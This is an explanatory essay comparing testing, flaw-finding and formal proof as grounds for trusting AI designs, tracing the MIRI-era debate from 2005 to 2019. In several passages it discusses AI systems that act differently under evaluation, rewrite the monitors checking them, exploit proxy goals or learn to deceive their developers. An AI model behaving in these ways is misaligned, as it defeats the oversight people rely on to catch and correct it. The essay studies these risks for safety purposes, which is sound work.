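# Testing, flaw-finding and formal proof as grounds for confidence that an AI design is safe

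## What a proof shows and what a test shows

Engineers have long had two grounds for confidence in a computer system. They can test it by running it and observing what it does, or they can prove mathematically that it meets a written statement of requirements. Researchers concerned with very powerful artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about which is needed to judge a design safe enough to use. Some hold that only a proof could justify trust in a system whose failure might be impossible to undo. Others hold that a determined search for flaws, together with experiments that establish limited claims about behaviour, can give comparable confidence without taking more time or money than developers can spare. This matters because a developer who uses a slow or expensive method may lose ground to rivals who do without it.

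Both camps address how confident one can be that an AI design is safe, and on what grounds. The answer depends on what a proof or a test establishes, which is easy to overstate in both cases.

A *specification* is an exact statement of what a system must or must not do. A *formal proof*, or *formal verification*, shows that a system meets its specification in every case the model of the system covers, using steps a machine can check line by line. A *test* is a single trial in which someone gives the system an input and compares what it does with what it should do. *Flaw-finding* is a deliberate search, through review, attack or audit, for ways a design can fail. It may find many flaws, but it does not prove that none remain. A *narrow safety property* is one limited, checkable claim about a system, such as an upper limit on how often it does one forbidden thing under stated conditions. A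 developer can try to prove such a claim or gather test results that bear on it.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as a procedure that takes a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property to check. The output is a yes or no answer to whether the property holds. A no typically comes with a counterexample, which is a run of the system in which the property fails.

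### A sorting program

A tester checking a program that sorts whole numbers into ascending order might enter 7, 3, 5 and confirm that it returns 3, 5, 7, then try a longer list, a list with repeats and an empty list. A few thousand such checks will probably catch most blunders, but they cover only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Computers commonly store a whole number in 32 binary digits, which allows about 4.3 billion values, so there are roughly 10^96 possible lists of just ten numbers, and lists can be much longer.

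To prove a sorting program correct, one first has to specify what it must do. The specification must say that the output is in ascending order, that it contains exactly the numbers in the input, each the same number of times, and that the program always finishes. The first condition is not enough on its own, because a program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it.

Suppose the program sorts by insertion, taking the numbers one at a time and putting each in its place among those it has already handled. The proof uses induction to show that after k steps, the first k numbers are in order and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the original. This holds at k = 1, because a single number is always in order. If it holds after k steps, the next step moves the next number left past every larger number, so the first k + 1 numbers are now in order. The step only moves numbers,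 so the list is still a rearrangement of the original. The claim therefore holds when k reaches the length of the list, at which point the program stops with the whole list sorted. The argument does not depend on which numbers the list contains or how many there are, so this short proof covers all 10^96 cases and every longer list.

An attempt at a proof can be useful even when it fails. De Gouw and de Boer tried to verify TimSort, the default sorting routine in Java, Android and Python, which they estimate runs on billions of devices. They could not complete the proof, and on closer analysis they found that the routine itself had a bug, which years of ordinary use had not made obvious.

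### Four levels, and the gaps between them

A proved program can still go wrong, and a distinction from software testing helps show where. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) separates four levels. The top level is the desired properties, the things that should always or never be true. The second is the specification, a precise description of what the system does, which may or may not secure those properties. The third is the implementation, the code that does it. The bottom level is reality, what happens when the code runs in the world, which is the level people care about. There is a gap between each level and the next.

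A formal proof closes the gap between specification and implementation but leaves the other two open. If the specification omits the clause about keeping all the numbers, there is a gap between property and specification, and even a correct proof can certify a program that throws data away.

The gap between implementation and reality is harder to see. *Extra, Extra* (Bloch, 2006) describes a bug in binary search, a method for finding an entry in a sorted list by looking at the middle and discarding the half that cannot contain it. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct and tested it before publishing it in a well-known textbook, and Bloch wrote a similar version for Java's standard library. Both contained the bug, which went unnoticed for two decades in the textbook and for about nine years in the library, until it broke somebody's program. The faulty line computed the midpoint by adding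 the two end positions and halving the sum. This is correct for whole numbers in mathematics, but a 32-bit machine integer cannot exceed 2^31 − 1. A larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for an entry at a position that does not exist. This happens only with lists of about a billion entries or more. Bloch's fix for the C language also had to be corrected, after a reader pointed out in 2008 that the language standard did not guarantee the result.

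Verification tools can model machine integers exactly, and a proof in such a tool would have exposed the midpoint error. Such a model covers more of the system but still leaves out the hardware, the compiler that translates code into machine instructions, and side channels, which are routes such as timing or power use through which a system leaks information outside its official outputs. Compiler bugs are one of the gaps that commenters on *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* discuss. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety*, an essay sympathetic to proof, argues that verification stops an attacker from exploiting a mismatch between code and specification, but not from exploiting side channels or a mismatch between specification and world. It therefore treats verification as one layer of defence among several. A proof's *trusted base* is everything that has to be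 right for the proof to mean anything, including the specification, the model of hardware and environment, the proof checker and the stated assumptions.

People disagree about how much the gap at the top matters. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects AI to make formal verification so much cheaper that nobody will need to read AI-written code, much as nobody now reads the machine code a compiler produces. AI agents might also help translate between formal specifications and natural language. He grants that subtleties could get lost in translation but thinks the risk is manageable. That seems right for a sorting routine, since anyone can read the three clauses of its specification and see whether they are the right ones. A commenter on *Is anyone working on formally verified AI toolchains* takes the opposite view about safety, arguing that safety properties are statements about the world,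 not about mathematical objects, and so are not the kind of thing one can prove.

Testing, by contrast, crosses all the gaps between the four levels at once, but only for the inputs tried. Hatfield-Dodds maintains Hypothesis, a library that lets a programmer write down a property ("the output is in order and has the same contents") and then generates inputs in search of a violation. This skips the specification and checks the property directly against the running code. A test on the real machine involves the real compiler, integers and memory, including whatever a modeller would have left out.

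### What a run of clean tests supports

Suppose that a system fails on each use with some unknown probability p, and that n independent trials have produced no failure. The chance of a clean run like that is (1 − p)^n. If p were large, the clean run would be a surprise, so one can look for the value of p at which it would be a one-in-twenty surprise:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

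Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, derive this upper limit for small trials of new treatments. When p is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, so np is close to −ln 0.05, which is 2.996. With no failures in n independent trials, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is therefore about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, offered this rule to surgeons reporting series of operations with no deaths, and recommended it for n above 30. At n = 30 the rule gives 10%, while the exact bound is 9.5%.

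This *failure-rate bound* is the highest rate still compatible, at the stated confidence, with the test results. Even a thousand clean trials leave room for a failure rate of 0.3%, and at that rate the next thousand uses would have about a 95% chance of including at least one failure. To support a claim of one failure in a million, a developer needs about three million clean trials, which suggests why reliability targets for aircraft and driverless cars are hard to confirm by testing. Weaker claims need far fewer trials. Carter and Woolson give the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages hearing in up to 31% of patients. If seven patients receive a protective treatment and none loses hearing, that is enough to conclude with 90% confidence that the rate with the treatment is below 31%.

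The bound also does not mean that there is a 95% chance the true rate is below 3/n. That claim requires a view of which rates were likely before testing began, which statisticians call a prior. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that priors meant to express ignorance can lead to conflicting estimates. After 100 trials without a failure, for example, a standard prior that treats all rates as equally likely gives an expected failure rate of about 1%, while another, the Jeffreys prior, gives about half that. They recommend using whatever real information one has about the system, and being open about it, rather than falling back on an upper limit that looks cautious.

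The derivation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Patients in a pilot study may be younger than those who later get the drug, and an AI model may meet requests after deployment that no tester thought of. A language model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave differently (*evaluation awareness*). The derivation further assumes that someone notices the failures that occur. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers who find no recorded harms to ask how thorough the methods for detecting harm were.

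The other assumption is that nobody is searching for the exceptions. For years the midpoint bug had a failure rate close to zero under ordinary use, because lists of a billion entries were rare. An attacker who could choose the list could have made the program fail every time. The 3/n bound applies only when inputs are drawn without malice, so it gives no protection against an opponent who picks them. A proof has a clear advantage here because it covers rare inputs as well as common ones, at least within its model.

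Flaw-finding is meant to recover some of that advantage by putting the searcher on the developer's side. How much confidence an unsuccessful search justifies depends on how good the searchers are. Suppose a design has a 50% chance of containing a serious flaw, and the team would find such a flaw 80% of the time. If they find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 17% (0.1 divided by 0.6). With a team that would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls to about 44%. An unsuccessful search by people of unknown skill is therefore hard to interpret.

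### The chance that the argument is unsound

Proofs have a limit of their own, and it has a simple formula. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider what to believe when a report concludes that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. The report gives the probability on the condition that its argument is sound. The probability that matters is

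P(failure) = P(failure | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(failure | argument unsound) × P(unsound).

In one example, a report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is one in a thousand. The overall risk is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure of one in a billion.

If the argument is a theorem that a certain AI design cannot fail, the first term is zero. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 2% chance the argument is unsound, perhaps because the specification leaves something out, and a 10% chance the design fails if the argument is unsound. The risk is then 0.10 × 0.02, or 0.2%. Strengthening the theorem doesn't lower this risk, because the theorem affects only the first term. Nobody has measured these two probabilities for an AI design, and Ord and colleagues concede that the chance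 of disaster given a bad argument is the hardest quantity in the formula to estimate.

"Probing the Improbable" divides the soundness of an argument into three parts: the background theory and the model built from it must both be adequate, and the calculations must be correct. Machine checking of a proof mainly tests the calculations. It would not have helped the designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test, who understood the physics but left a reaction involving lithium-7 out of their model. They predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15.

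A case from particle physics shows how such flaws arise and how much harm they do. A safety analysis for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, an American accelerator, put the chance of creating a planet-destroying form of matter below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues point out that if each of the analysis's roughly 30 steps had a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the chance of error overall would be 0.3%, more than a million times the risk estimate. The analysis was in fact flawed, because it treated the Earth's survival as evidence of safety even though nobody would be around to observe the Earth's destruction. The collider had run for five years before Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this. Their corrected estimate of the risk was even lower.

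That pattern may be common. Gwern's *The Existential Risk of Math Errors* collects anecdotes about faulty published proofs. In one, an editor says that most new results in the papers he handled were true, but perhaps half the proofs were wrong. If so, the chance of failure given an unsound argument could be well under 10%. The binary search story also fits, because the program worked for nearly everyone. But Gwern also reports that Sandberg doubts mathematicians' instinct for true statements extends to risk assessment, and a proof about an AI system in the world looks more like risk assessment than pure mathematics.

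A separate argument for safety can shrink the second term. If it also has a 2% chance of being unsound, and its flaws are independent of those in the theorem, the chance that both fail is 0.04% and the risk drops to 0.004%. Independence is hard to achieve. Two proofs from the same specification share its omissions, but a proof and a programme of tests plausibly fail for different reasons. Ord and colleagues also recommend having a "red" team of devil's advocates challenge the experts who make the assessment, which amounts to flaw-finding applied to the argument itself.

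The formula also applies to tests, since the 3/n bound is itself an argument that may be unsound, but it affects their results less. Adding 0.2% to a 10% risk claimed on the strength of tests changes it little, while adding it to a claimed risk of one in a billion raises the total to about 0.2%. The 0.2% is the chance that the design fails at all, whereas 3/n is a rate per use, so the risk it describes accumulates as use continues.

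### Why a neural network is harder to specify

The sorting program had a three-clause specification and steps that a person could follow, but a trained neural network usually has neither. Its behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a collection of examples. Seshia and colleagues ask what the specification would be for the part of a self-driving car that tells humans from other objects. Nobody can define an image of a pedestrian in terms of pixels, which is largely why engineers train a network for the job. Instead of a specification, they have a set of labelled pictures, which fixes the right answer only for those pictures. The implementation is also difficult to model because it is large and its arithmetic is rounded. Hatfield-Dodds objects that proofs that treat this arithmetic as exact are irrelevant to the real network.

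Seshia and colleagues suggest instead a specification for the whole vehicle, which must keep a minimum distance from every object while it is moving. This requirement is easy to state exactly without defining a pedestrian, but verifying it requires a model of the environment. For a car, that includes rush-hour traffic, and they doubt that anyone can even list all the relevant variables. If the model is made cautious by allowing other road users to do almost anything, the verifier reports so many false dangers that its output is useless.

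The remaining option is a narrow property of the network itself. One example is that the label on a given image stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a set amount. This property is useful because tiny changes that a person might not notice can make a learned classifier give the wrong label, and it is exact enough to prove. But a network that labelled every image "empty road" would satisfy it, just as the empty list satisfied "in ascending order". In this case, nobody knows how to write the missing clause.

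## The dispute over provably safe AI, 2005 to 2019

The argument over whether a powerful AI needs a proof of safety began at the Singularity Institute, a small American organisation, well before neural networks dominated the field. The institute, which renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013, worked on what its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky called Friendly AI, an AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way as it grows more capable. Yudkowsky expected such a system to improve itself by rewriting its own program, perhaps a great many times, and he wanted to know how its goals could stay the same through all those changes.

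### Ten steps and ten thousand

Yudkowsky described what he hoped proof could do in a mailing-list comment of September 2005. Luke Muehlhauser's October 2013 post for MIRI, *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*, reproduces the comment in a note. Yudkowsky began with computer chips. He wrote that no known algorithm could prove a processor design correct by itself within the age of the universe, but that a machine can check the whole proof if people choose the lemmas, the intermediate results on the way to a theorem. This doesn't make the theorem certain, because the axioms might contradict one another, and anything can be proved from contradictory axioms. But he argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof of ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof of ten.

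The chance of error in an informal argument grows with its length. If each step independently has a one-in-ten-thousand chance of being wrong, an argument of ten steps has about a 0.1% chance of containing an error, and one of ten thousand steps has about a 63% chance (1 − (1 − 0.0001)^10,000). Length matters less for a formal proof, because a proof checker applies the same few rules at every step. If the axioms are contradictory, short and long proofs are equally worthless. A long proof may be somewhat more likely to trigger a rare bug in the checker, but a second checker written by other people can guard against that.

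The remark is right about steps, but theorems with very long proofs often have long statements too. A theorem about a whole processor needs a description of everything the processor should do, and each clause is another chance to leave something out, as with the sorting specification that didn't require the output to keep the original numbers. Such errors do accumulate with size. Yudkowsky partly avoided this problem because the AI he had in mind would prove each of its own rewrites correct, and could perhaps use one specification for all of them. He admitted that this required an AI able to reason deductively at least as efficiently as a human mathematician, and that building one might be as hard as building AI itself.

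### A billion rewrites

In January 2013 Yudkowsky used the same idea to explain why he thought proof was necessary. He was replying to critics who, he felt, had accused the institute of chasing an imaginary perfect safety. He wrote that he was instead concerned that each self-modification might carry its own chance of corrupting the AI's goals, even if all the earlier ones had gone well. Over a billion modifications, such a chance would add up to near certainty.

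If p is the chance of corruption at each rewrite and n is the number of rewrites, the chance of at least one corruption is

1 − (1 − p)^n, which is close to 1 − e^(−np) when p is small.

Yudkowsky gave no value for p. If p is one in a billion and there are a billion rewrites, the total risk is 1 − e^(−1), or about 63%. If p is ten times larger, the risk is 99.995%. If p is one in a trillion, the risk is only 0.1%. "Any" chance is therefore too strong, but the required reliability is still very high. To keep the total risk at 1%, p must be about one in 100 billion. A developer relying on testing alone would need about 300 billion trials without a failure to support that figure, by the 3/n rule. If the premises hold, the argument is a good reason not to rely on tests of individual rewrites.

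The argument depends most on the premise that corruptions are independent, which is doubtful. Suppose instead that all corruptions have a single cause, so that either every rewrite goes wrong or none does. If the chance of corruption at any given rewrite is still one in a billion, the chance of trouble over a billion rewrites is also one in a billion, compared with 63% under independence. The total risk therefore can't be estimated from the per-rewrite chance without also knowing how the failures are related.

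There is reason to expect errors in different rewrites to share causes, since the same AI would make every rewrite with the same methods and the same understanding of its goals. If the method is sound, a billion rewrites may be about as safe as a thousand, and if it is unsound, the trouble may show up early. The chance of error could also fall as the AI gets better at checking its work. If the first rewrite carries a 1% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total risk stays below 2% however many rewrites follow. But the risk has to shrink fast enough. If the kth rewrite carries a risk of 1% divided by k, the total reaches about 19% after a billion rewrites and keeps climbing.

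The formula also treats corruption as permanent. If a monitor catches 99% of corruptions and restores the previous version, the risk over a billion rewrites falls from 63% to about 1% when p is one in a billion. A participant in the 2013 discussion suggested something similar, in which certain wrong actions would violate a fixed condition and signal that the AI's goals or decision-making had gone wrong. Yudkowsky saw some use in this but pointed out that the monitor would be part of the code the AI could rewrite. The monitor would survive only if the AI's own goals led it to regard being suspended and examined as good, and nobody knew how to design such goals.

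Formal proof had an open problem with self-modifying AI. Suppose an AI reasons in some formal system and accepts a rewritten version of itself only if it can prove that whatever the new version proves is true. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, if a system can prove "if P is provable here, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this conditional for every P would therefore prove every statement, including the false ones. A consistent system thus cannot prove in general that what it proves is true, so the AI could approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system but not one that reasons in the same system. After enough rewrites, little reasoning power would be left. MIRI's researchers called this the Löbian obstacle and looked for ways around it, including rules that let a system accept some of its own proofs as reliable under controlled conditions. In 2016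 an outside reviewer noted that one of their papers implemented such a rule but gave no case study of its use, according to MIRI's comments on the reviews. The method that was supposed to stop errors from accumulating had not yet been demonstrated on a self-modifying program.

A weaker version of Yudkowsky's argument still holds. A developer who lets an AI change itself many times should ask whether errors accumulate, because they can even when the error rate per change is low. Proof is one way to prevent this. Shared methods, falling error rates and outside repair are others, and Yudkowsky gave no general reason why they must fail.

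### The race against less careful teams

Yudkowsky was replying to two critics, Joshua Fox and Kaj Sotala, who had both worked with the institute. As they understood its plan, the institute would first develop a perfect theory of Friendly AI, then use it to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI with abilities across the whole human range, before anyone else did. They doubted that the second step was possible, because a team willing to use a variety of imperfect techniques would have a decisive lead over one that had to work everything out from pure theory. A developer's *competitiveness cost* is the time, money or capability it loses relative to rivals by accepting a safety constraint. Fox and Sotala thought the institute's would be so high that it would lose the race.

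Fox and Sotala were not persuaded that research on Friendly AI would bring an actual system much closer, despite the reply that safety cannot be added afterwards and that the research would therefore also yield a better basic design. They compared the institute's theory with AIXI, a mathematical description of an ideal learning agent that its supporters had scaled down into toy programs. They expected any working AGI based on the institute's theory to depart just as far from its mathematical origins, so a proof about the theory might establish little about the program. The proof might also be wrong. They observed that Yudkowsky himself wrote a good deal about treating mathematical beliefs as uncertain, and that the same caution ought to apply to a proof of friendliness.

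Fox and Sotala compared two strategies. The theoretical strategy had a 10% chance of success and would provide complete safety if it succeeded. The imperfect strategy had a 40% chance of success, but even then only a 40% chance of being safe. The overall chance of a safe outcome is therefore 10% for the theoretical strategy and 16% (0.40 × 0.40) for the imperfect one. The imperfect strategy stays ahead as long as its chance of being safe, once achieved, is above 25%.

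Yudkowsky denied that the chance was anywhere near 25%. He had seen many people propose ideas that they would give a 40% chance of working, and he was confident that the true chance was zero. He argued that someone content with 40% never examines the problem closely enough to find out that the chance of disaster is nearly 100% instead of 60%, and that only people who hold themselves to a higher standard discover what is wrong with their first design.

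This is a plausible account of how people become overconfident, and the failed proof that exposed the TimSort bug fits it well. But it supports lowering the 40% estimate by some unknown amount, not setting it to zero. The compounding argument doesn't justify zero either. A 40% estimate can mean a 40% chance that an informal method keeps the AI's goals stable through every rewrite and a 60% chance that it corrupts them at some steady rate. The chance of disaster after a billion rewrites is then about 60%, as the critics would say. It approaches 100% only if one already believes that no informal method could be stable.

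Fox and Sotala had anticipated a very confident answer. They wrote that people predict so poorly that an intuitive estimate of 99% really means about 70%. If the imperfect strategy has a 99% chance of failing even when achieved, its overall chance of success is 0.4%, far below the 10% for the theoretical strategy. If the chance of failure is instead 70%, the overall chance of success is 12%, and the imperfect strategy is again slightly ahead. The comparison therefore depends on how much one trusts a single person's judgement of untested ideas. The 10% estimate was no better founded, and the numbers were mainly useful for showing the structure of the disagreement.

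Fox and Sotala wanted the institute to pursue theory and imperfect safety measures in parallel. If the two strategies were independent and neither drew resources from the other, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.90 × 0.84, or about 24%. That estimate is too high, because an unsafe AI that arrived first might leave nobody to complete the other project. They conceded that if the first AGI would inevitably improve itself to overwhelming power very soon after its creation, imperfect measures would be useless and the institute would have to pursue pure theory, however poor the odds. But they thought a slower transition was possible, in which cautious developers could keep moderately capable systems under control while others finished something more trustworthy.

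One participant replied that a slow transition wouldn't help much, because people cannot debug a poorly understood AI without an accurate idea of what they want it to do. On this view, a theory of what counts as friendly is necessary however fast the transition is. That is a fair point about the need for a specification, but it doesn't show that the AI must be proved to meet that specification.

A member of the institute's staff conceded that there was no reason to expect its design to be ahead in the race to build AGI, and that it probably wouldn't be. The institute could try to take the lead, the staff member said, and could also try to influence whoever was ahead. This concession matters more than the exchange about percentages, because if the people with the proof are unlikely to build the first AGI, the proof has to be one that the people in the lead would be willing to use.

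Yudkowsky ended his reply with advice that was closer to his critics' position than the rest of the reply. He suggested that they isolate a subproblem and ask how they could solve it and know that they had solved it, instead of imagining whole schemes with a 40% chance of working. A narrow safety property is such a subproblem, and experiments as well as proofs can sometimes show that it holds.

### What "provable" means in cryptography

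By October 2013 MIRI was trying to correct the impression that it promised certainty. Its post on mathematical proofs takes most of its examples from cryptography, where people had been calling systems "provably secure" for decades. The examples show how a system can have a valid security proof and still be open to attack.

In 1979 Michael Rabin published an encryption system. The user picks two large primes, keeps them secret and publishes their product, n. To encrypt a message, expressed as a number, the sender squares it, divides the result by n and keeps the remainder. Decrypting means finding a number whose square leaves that remainder, which is easy for someone who knows the two primes. Rabin proved that anyone who could decrypt efficiently without the primes could also factor n efficiently.

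The proof shows that breaking the system is as hard as factoring. As MIRI points out, this does not prove that the system is secure, because nobody has proved that factoring is hard. The proof also covers only an attacker who works from the encrypted message alone. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an attacker who could trick the user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice would have a much better chance of breaking the system.

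An example with small numbers shows why. Let the primes be 7 and 11, so n is 77. The attacker picks 10, squares it to get 100, and divides by 77, leaving a remainder of 23. The attacker then asks the user to decrypt 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder, namely 10, 32, 45 and 67, and the user cannot tell which one the attacker started from. If the answer is 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77. If the answer is 32, the difference is 22, which shares the factor 11. Either of these answers reveals the secret primes and the other two do not, so each attempt succeeds about half the time. Finding a common factor is fast even for enormous numbers. Rabin's proof uses the same calculation to turn a method of decryption into a method of factoring, so the reasoning that supports the security claim also provides the attack.

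Rabin's mathematics was correct, but his formal requirement did not cover an attacker who could ask for decryptions. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher similarly attacked an early version of the widely used RSA system, using the error messages it returned after failed attempts. Sometimes the mathematics itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues proposed a new kind of digital signature with a four-page security proof. Two years later Hwang and colleagues easily broke the scheme, whose proof contained an error nobody had noticed. In the 2013 discussion, a cryptography research assistant recalled a theorem in a major peer-reviewed journal that turned out to be false when a student tried to implement it. The assistant still took Yudkowsky's side, arguing that no professional cryptographer expects perfect safety and that it is unfair to accuse defenders of proof of promising it.

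For AI, MIRI concluded that nobody can be completely certain that a formal definition of friendliness captures everything people care about, or that the reasoning contains no errors. The formula for unsound arguments is based on the same two doubts. MIRI added that friendliness seems much harder to specify than security or safety, because specifying it involves a lot of philosophy, which people are notoriously bad at.

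MIRI's staff therefore tried to avoid the phrase "provably Friendly". The post at first reported that its author could find no instance of Yudkowsky using it. A year later a reader supplied several passages that came close. In one, from October 2008, Yudkowsky mentioned "provably correct Friendly AI". In another, from that December, he wrote that the only way he could see to aim an AI narrowly enough involved provably correct or provably noncatastrophic self-modification. Critics therefore had some excuse for misunderstanding him. According to the post, he probably meant proofs about the AI's internal structure, which would raise confidence in its friendliness, and not proofs about what it would do in the physical world. This fits the 2005 comment, which is about rewrites.

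Even so, MIRI still took a strong position on Friendly AI. It said that a proved design might work, but "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Yudkowsky had said much the same in 2012 about proving self-modification stable. The examples from cryptography support the modest first claim well, but not the second. The main argument for the second was that errors compound, which relied on a weak premise of independence. According to the post, developers also might not need to verify a whole AGI, since an early system could have several layers, with only the top controlling layer built to be suitable for proof. Confidence in the remaining layers would then have to come from elsewhere, most obviously from testing and review.

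### The 2019 exchange

The question came up again six years later, when most AI systems were neural networks. MIRI's *September 2019 Newsletter* (2019) pointed readers to a forum discussion of "proof-level guarantees" in AI safety. A sceptic had started the discussion the month before by distinguishing two claims that people often conflated. The normative claim is that, because extinction would be so bad, it is irresponsible to build powerful AI without something close to a proof that it will be beneficial. The empirical claim is that catastrophe is nearly inevitable without such a proof. The sceptic was unsure about the normative claim and rejected the empirical one. In earlier conversations, people who had seemed to accept the empirical claim often turned out to hold only the normative one.

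Requiring a high standard of evidence doesn't imply that every design that falls short of it will fail. Someone can think that an untested bridge has a 5% chance of falling and also that nobody should open it to traffic. One participant defended a high standard for AI on the grounds that a rough case is enough to show that a system might be dangerous, but a case for switching it on has to be strong, with a few assumptions that each seem very likely and that together rule out disaster. This participant expected proofs of supporting claims, such as limits on certain kinds of error in what the system learns, rather than a proof that "the AI will do good". The sceptic replied that developers would almost certainly deploy AGI with less confidence than anyone would like, whatever the standard ought to be, and so cared more about which work would reduce the risk in practice.

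The sceptic summarised the case for the empirical claim, which starts from the premise that powerful AI will change the world enormously, for better or worse. Human values are complicated, the argument goes, and most ways of getting them slightly wrong lead to terrible outcomes, so only a proof could rule out all of these errors. The sceptic thought this would be about right if developers had to write down a goal and give it to a perfect maximiser, but saw no reason to think they had to build AI that way. Another participant replied that a useful AI would need at least to stop other people's dangerous AI projects, and that anything capable of that would be planning and optimising on some level, whatever its designers called it.

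Much of the discussion concerned warning signs. One participant expected smaller failures to come before catastrophic ones and to have the same underlying causes, so that researchers would notice, understand and fix them. Others doubted this, because a system might pursue a stand-in for what people want that works well only until the system is clever enough to exploit the difference. The first participant replied that people had already seen this with recommendation systems that maximise clicks, and that the developers of a much more capable system would know to look for it, but agreed when pressed that this reasoning could not give anyone more than 99% confidence.

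That concession seems right, and it shows fairly precisely where the disagreement lies. Expecting warning signs is a reasonable part of a case for safety if 90% or 95% is enough, or is the best anyone will get, but not if a developer wants 99.9%. A proof might not reach 99.9% either, given the chance that its specification is wrong.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, took a position close to the sceptic's in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah*, recorded in August 2019. He had less faith than MIRI that anyone could write proofs of safety for AI systems, and more faith that researchers would fix problems as they arose. Asked about arguments that AI would be safe by default, he said he partially endorsed them.

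### Can one test for what one cannot define?

The longest exchange in the forum discussion was between the sceptic and a defender of the empirical claim, who compared a powerful AI to a genie with no concern for the wisher. The defender expected the genie to find a loophole in a wish that people had checked with only an intuitive argument and a few tests, because it would be cleverer than the people who wrote the tests. The sceptic had a broader idea of testing than feeding in inputs and observing outputs. Researchers might also ask what the AI would do in a hypothetical situation where it had great power, or look inside it to see whether it considers deceiving people before it acts. The sceptic admitted that nobody yet had the techniques needed to interpret an AI's internal workings in this way.

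The defender was willing to suppose that such techniques existed but thought they would make proof easy too. If researchers could recognise when a system was checking whether deception would succeed, a team of experts could probably, within a year or two, build a system that provably never makes that check. The sceptic strongly disagreed, because a test has to examine only one situation while a proof has to cover every possible one. An observer can often tell from a conversation whether Bob is manipulating Alice, but it is harder to prove that Bob will never manipulate anyone.

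The defender replied by comparing the problem to proving a sorting program correct. A programmer can do this without considering every possible list, because being in order comes down to comparisons between pairs of numbers. Understanding this yields both the program and most of the proof. In the same way, the defender argued, once researchers understood what it means for an AI to be aligned with human wishes, they could build one that passes the check by construction. The relevant comparison would then be between the difficulty of building something provably correct and that of building something that merely happens to be correct.

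This answer works for sorting, as the inductive proof of the insertion method shows. But it depends on a clean definition, and on that point the sceptic had the stronger argument. Deception, wanting and alignment may have no formal definition that classifies every case correctly, though people can reliably identify extreme cases, such as someone lying about having emptied a bank account. A tester can use only the clear cases, but a proof needs a definition that also settles the borderline ones. If the definition settles them wrongly, even a correct proof will establish the wrong property.

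Still, a test for flagrant deception gives evidence only about flagrant deception. An AI under pressure to pass such tests might learn borderline behaviour that people disagree about calling deceptive. The sceptic thought the strongest argument for proof was that an AI might be an adversary, in which case passing tests would count for little. But the sceptic replied that developers could gain confidence by other means that the AI would not become an adversary. A system that learns to work against its developers must at some point learn that this is worthwhile, and somebody might notice when it does. That depends on how well people can observe what a system learns, which was an open question in 2019.

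### Proof as a sign of understanding

After several rounds, the defender restated the case in a way that made proof itself less important. On this account, proofs are evidence that the designers understand the system, not the cause of its safety. If nobody can prove anything important about an AI, it is very unlikely that anyone understands it well enough to predict whether it is safe.

MIRI's researchers had already argued in their technical agenda that testing combined with a gut feeling is insufficient, however extensive the testing, and that a formal understanding is needed as well. This would include an exact account of the problem the system is supposed to solve and of why this particular system should solve it. As a warning, they cited a circuit that Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had produced by artificial evolution. The goal was an oscillator, which produces a regular signal, but the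 evolved circuit worked as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. Its output in the laboratory was what the experiment called for, but someone who understood how it worked would have known not to rely on it anywhere else.

One text quoted in the forum discussion sketches what such an understanding might look like for a neural network. The writer wants to replace "I believe my AGI won't want to kill anyone" with a more structured claim. The claim would be that some settings of the network's weights would lead it to work out how to kill its programmers, but training can only reach settings with certain properties, and no setting with those properties would do so. The writer concedes that this is still too vague, but others could challenge a specific step in it, for instance by training a network and finding that its weights lack those properties.

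The sceptic suggested that defenders of proof were ignoring how engineers actually work, and pointed to wind tunnels and crash tests as signs that other fields place most of their confidence in expensive testing. The defender knew of no field that does. In the defender's account, engineers start with the principles that govern a system and design something that ought to be safe according to those principles. They test it afterwards as a double-check, not as the main reason for believing the design is safe. Testing catches simple slips, such as confusing metric with other units, and phenomena nobody thought of, such as the effect of wind on a bridge.

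This seems largely right as a description of bridge-building, and it explains why a modest number of tests can be so persuasive there. Engineers can learn about other crashes from a crash test of one car because they know how metal bends. Without such knowledge, the same test is one trial out of n and supports only the failure-rate bound. But this is a reason to want understanding, not proof in particular, since engineers understood a great deal about bridges without machine-checked theorems. The absence of a proof is weak evidence of ignorance when nobody has tried to find one, and even weaker evidence when the property has no formal definition. A researcher could also show understanding by correctly predicting how an AI will behave in new situations. A proof also does not guarantee understanding, since a machine might produce one that no person follows.

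The sceptic also thought that people routinely have good reason to be confident in a plan without proof or trial and error. For example, they can plan how to catch a flight without proving that the plan will work or missing several flights first. Another participant agreed, but added that no one can say exactly why such informal reasoning works, so it may fail without warning when people apply it to systems far more capable than themselves.

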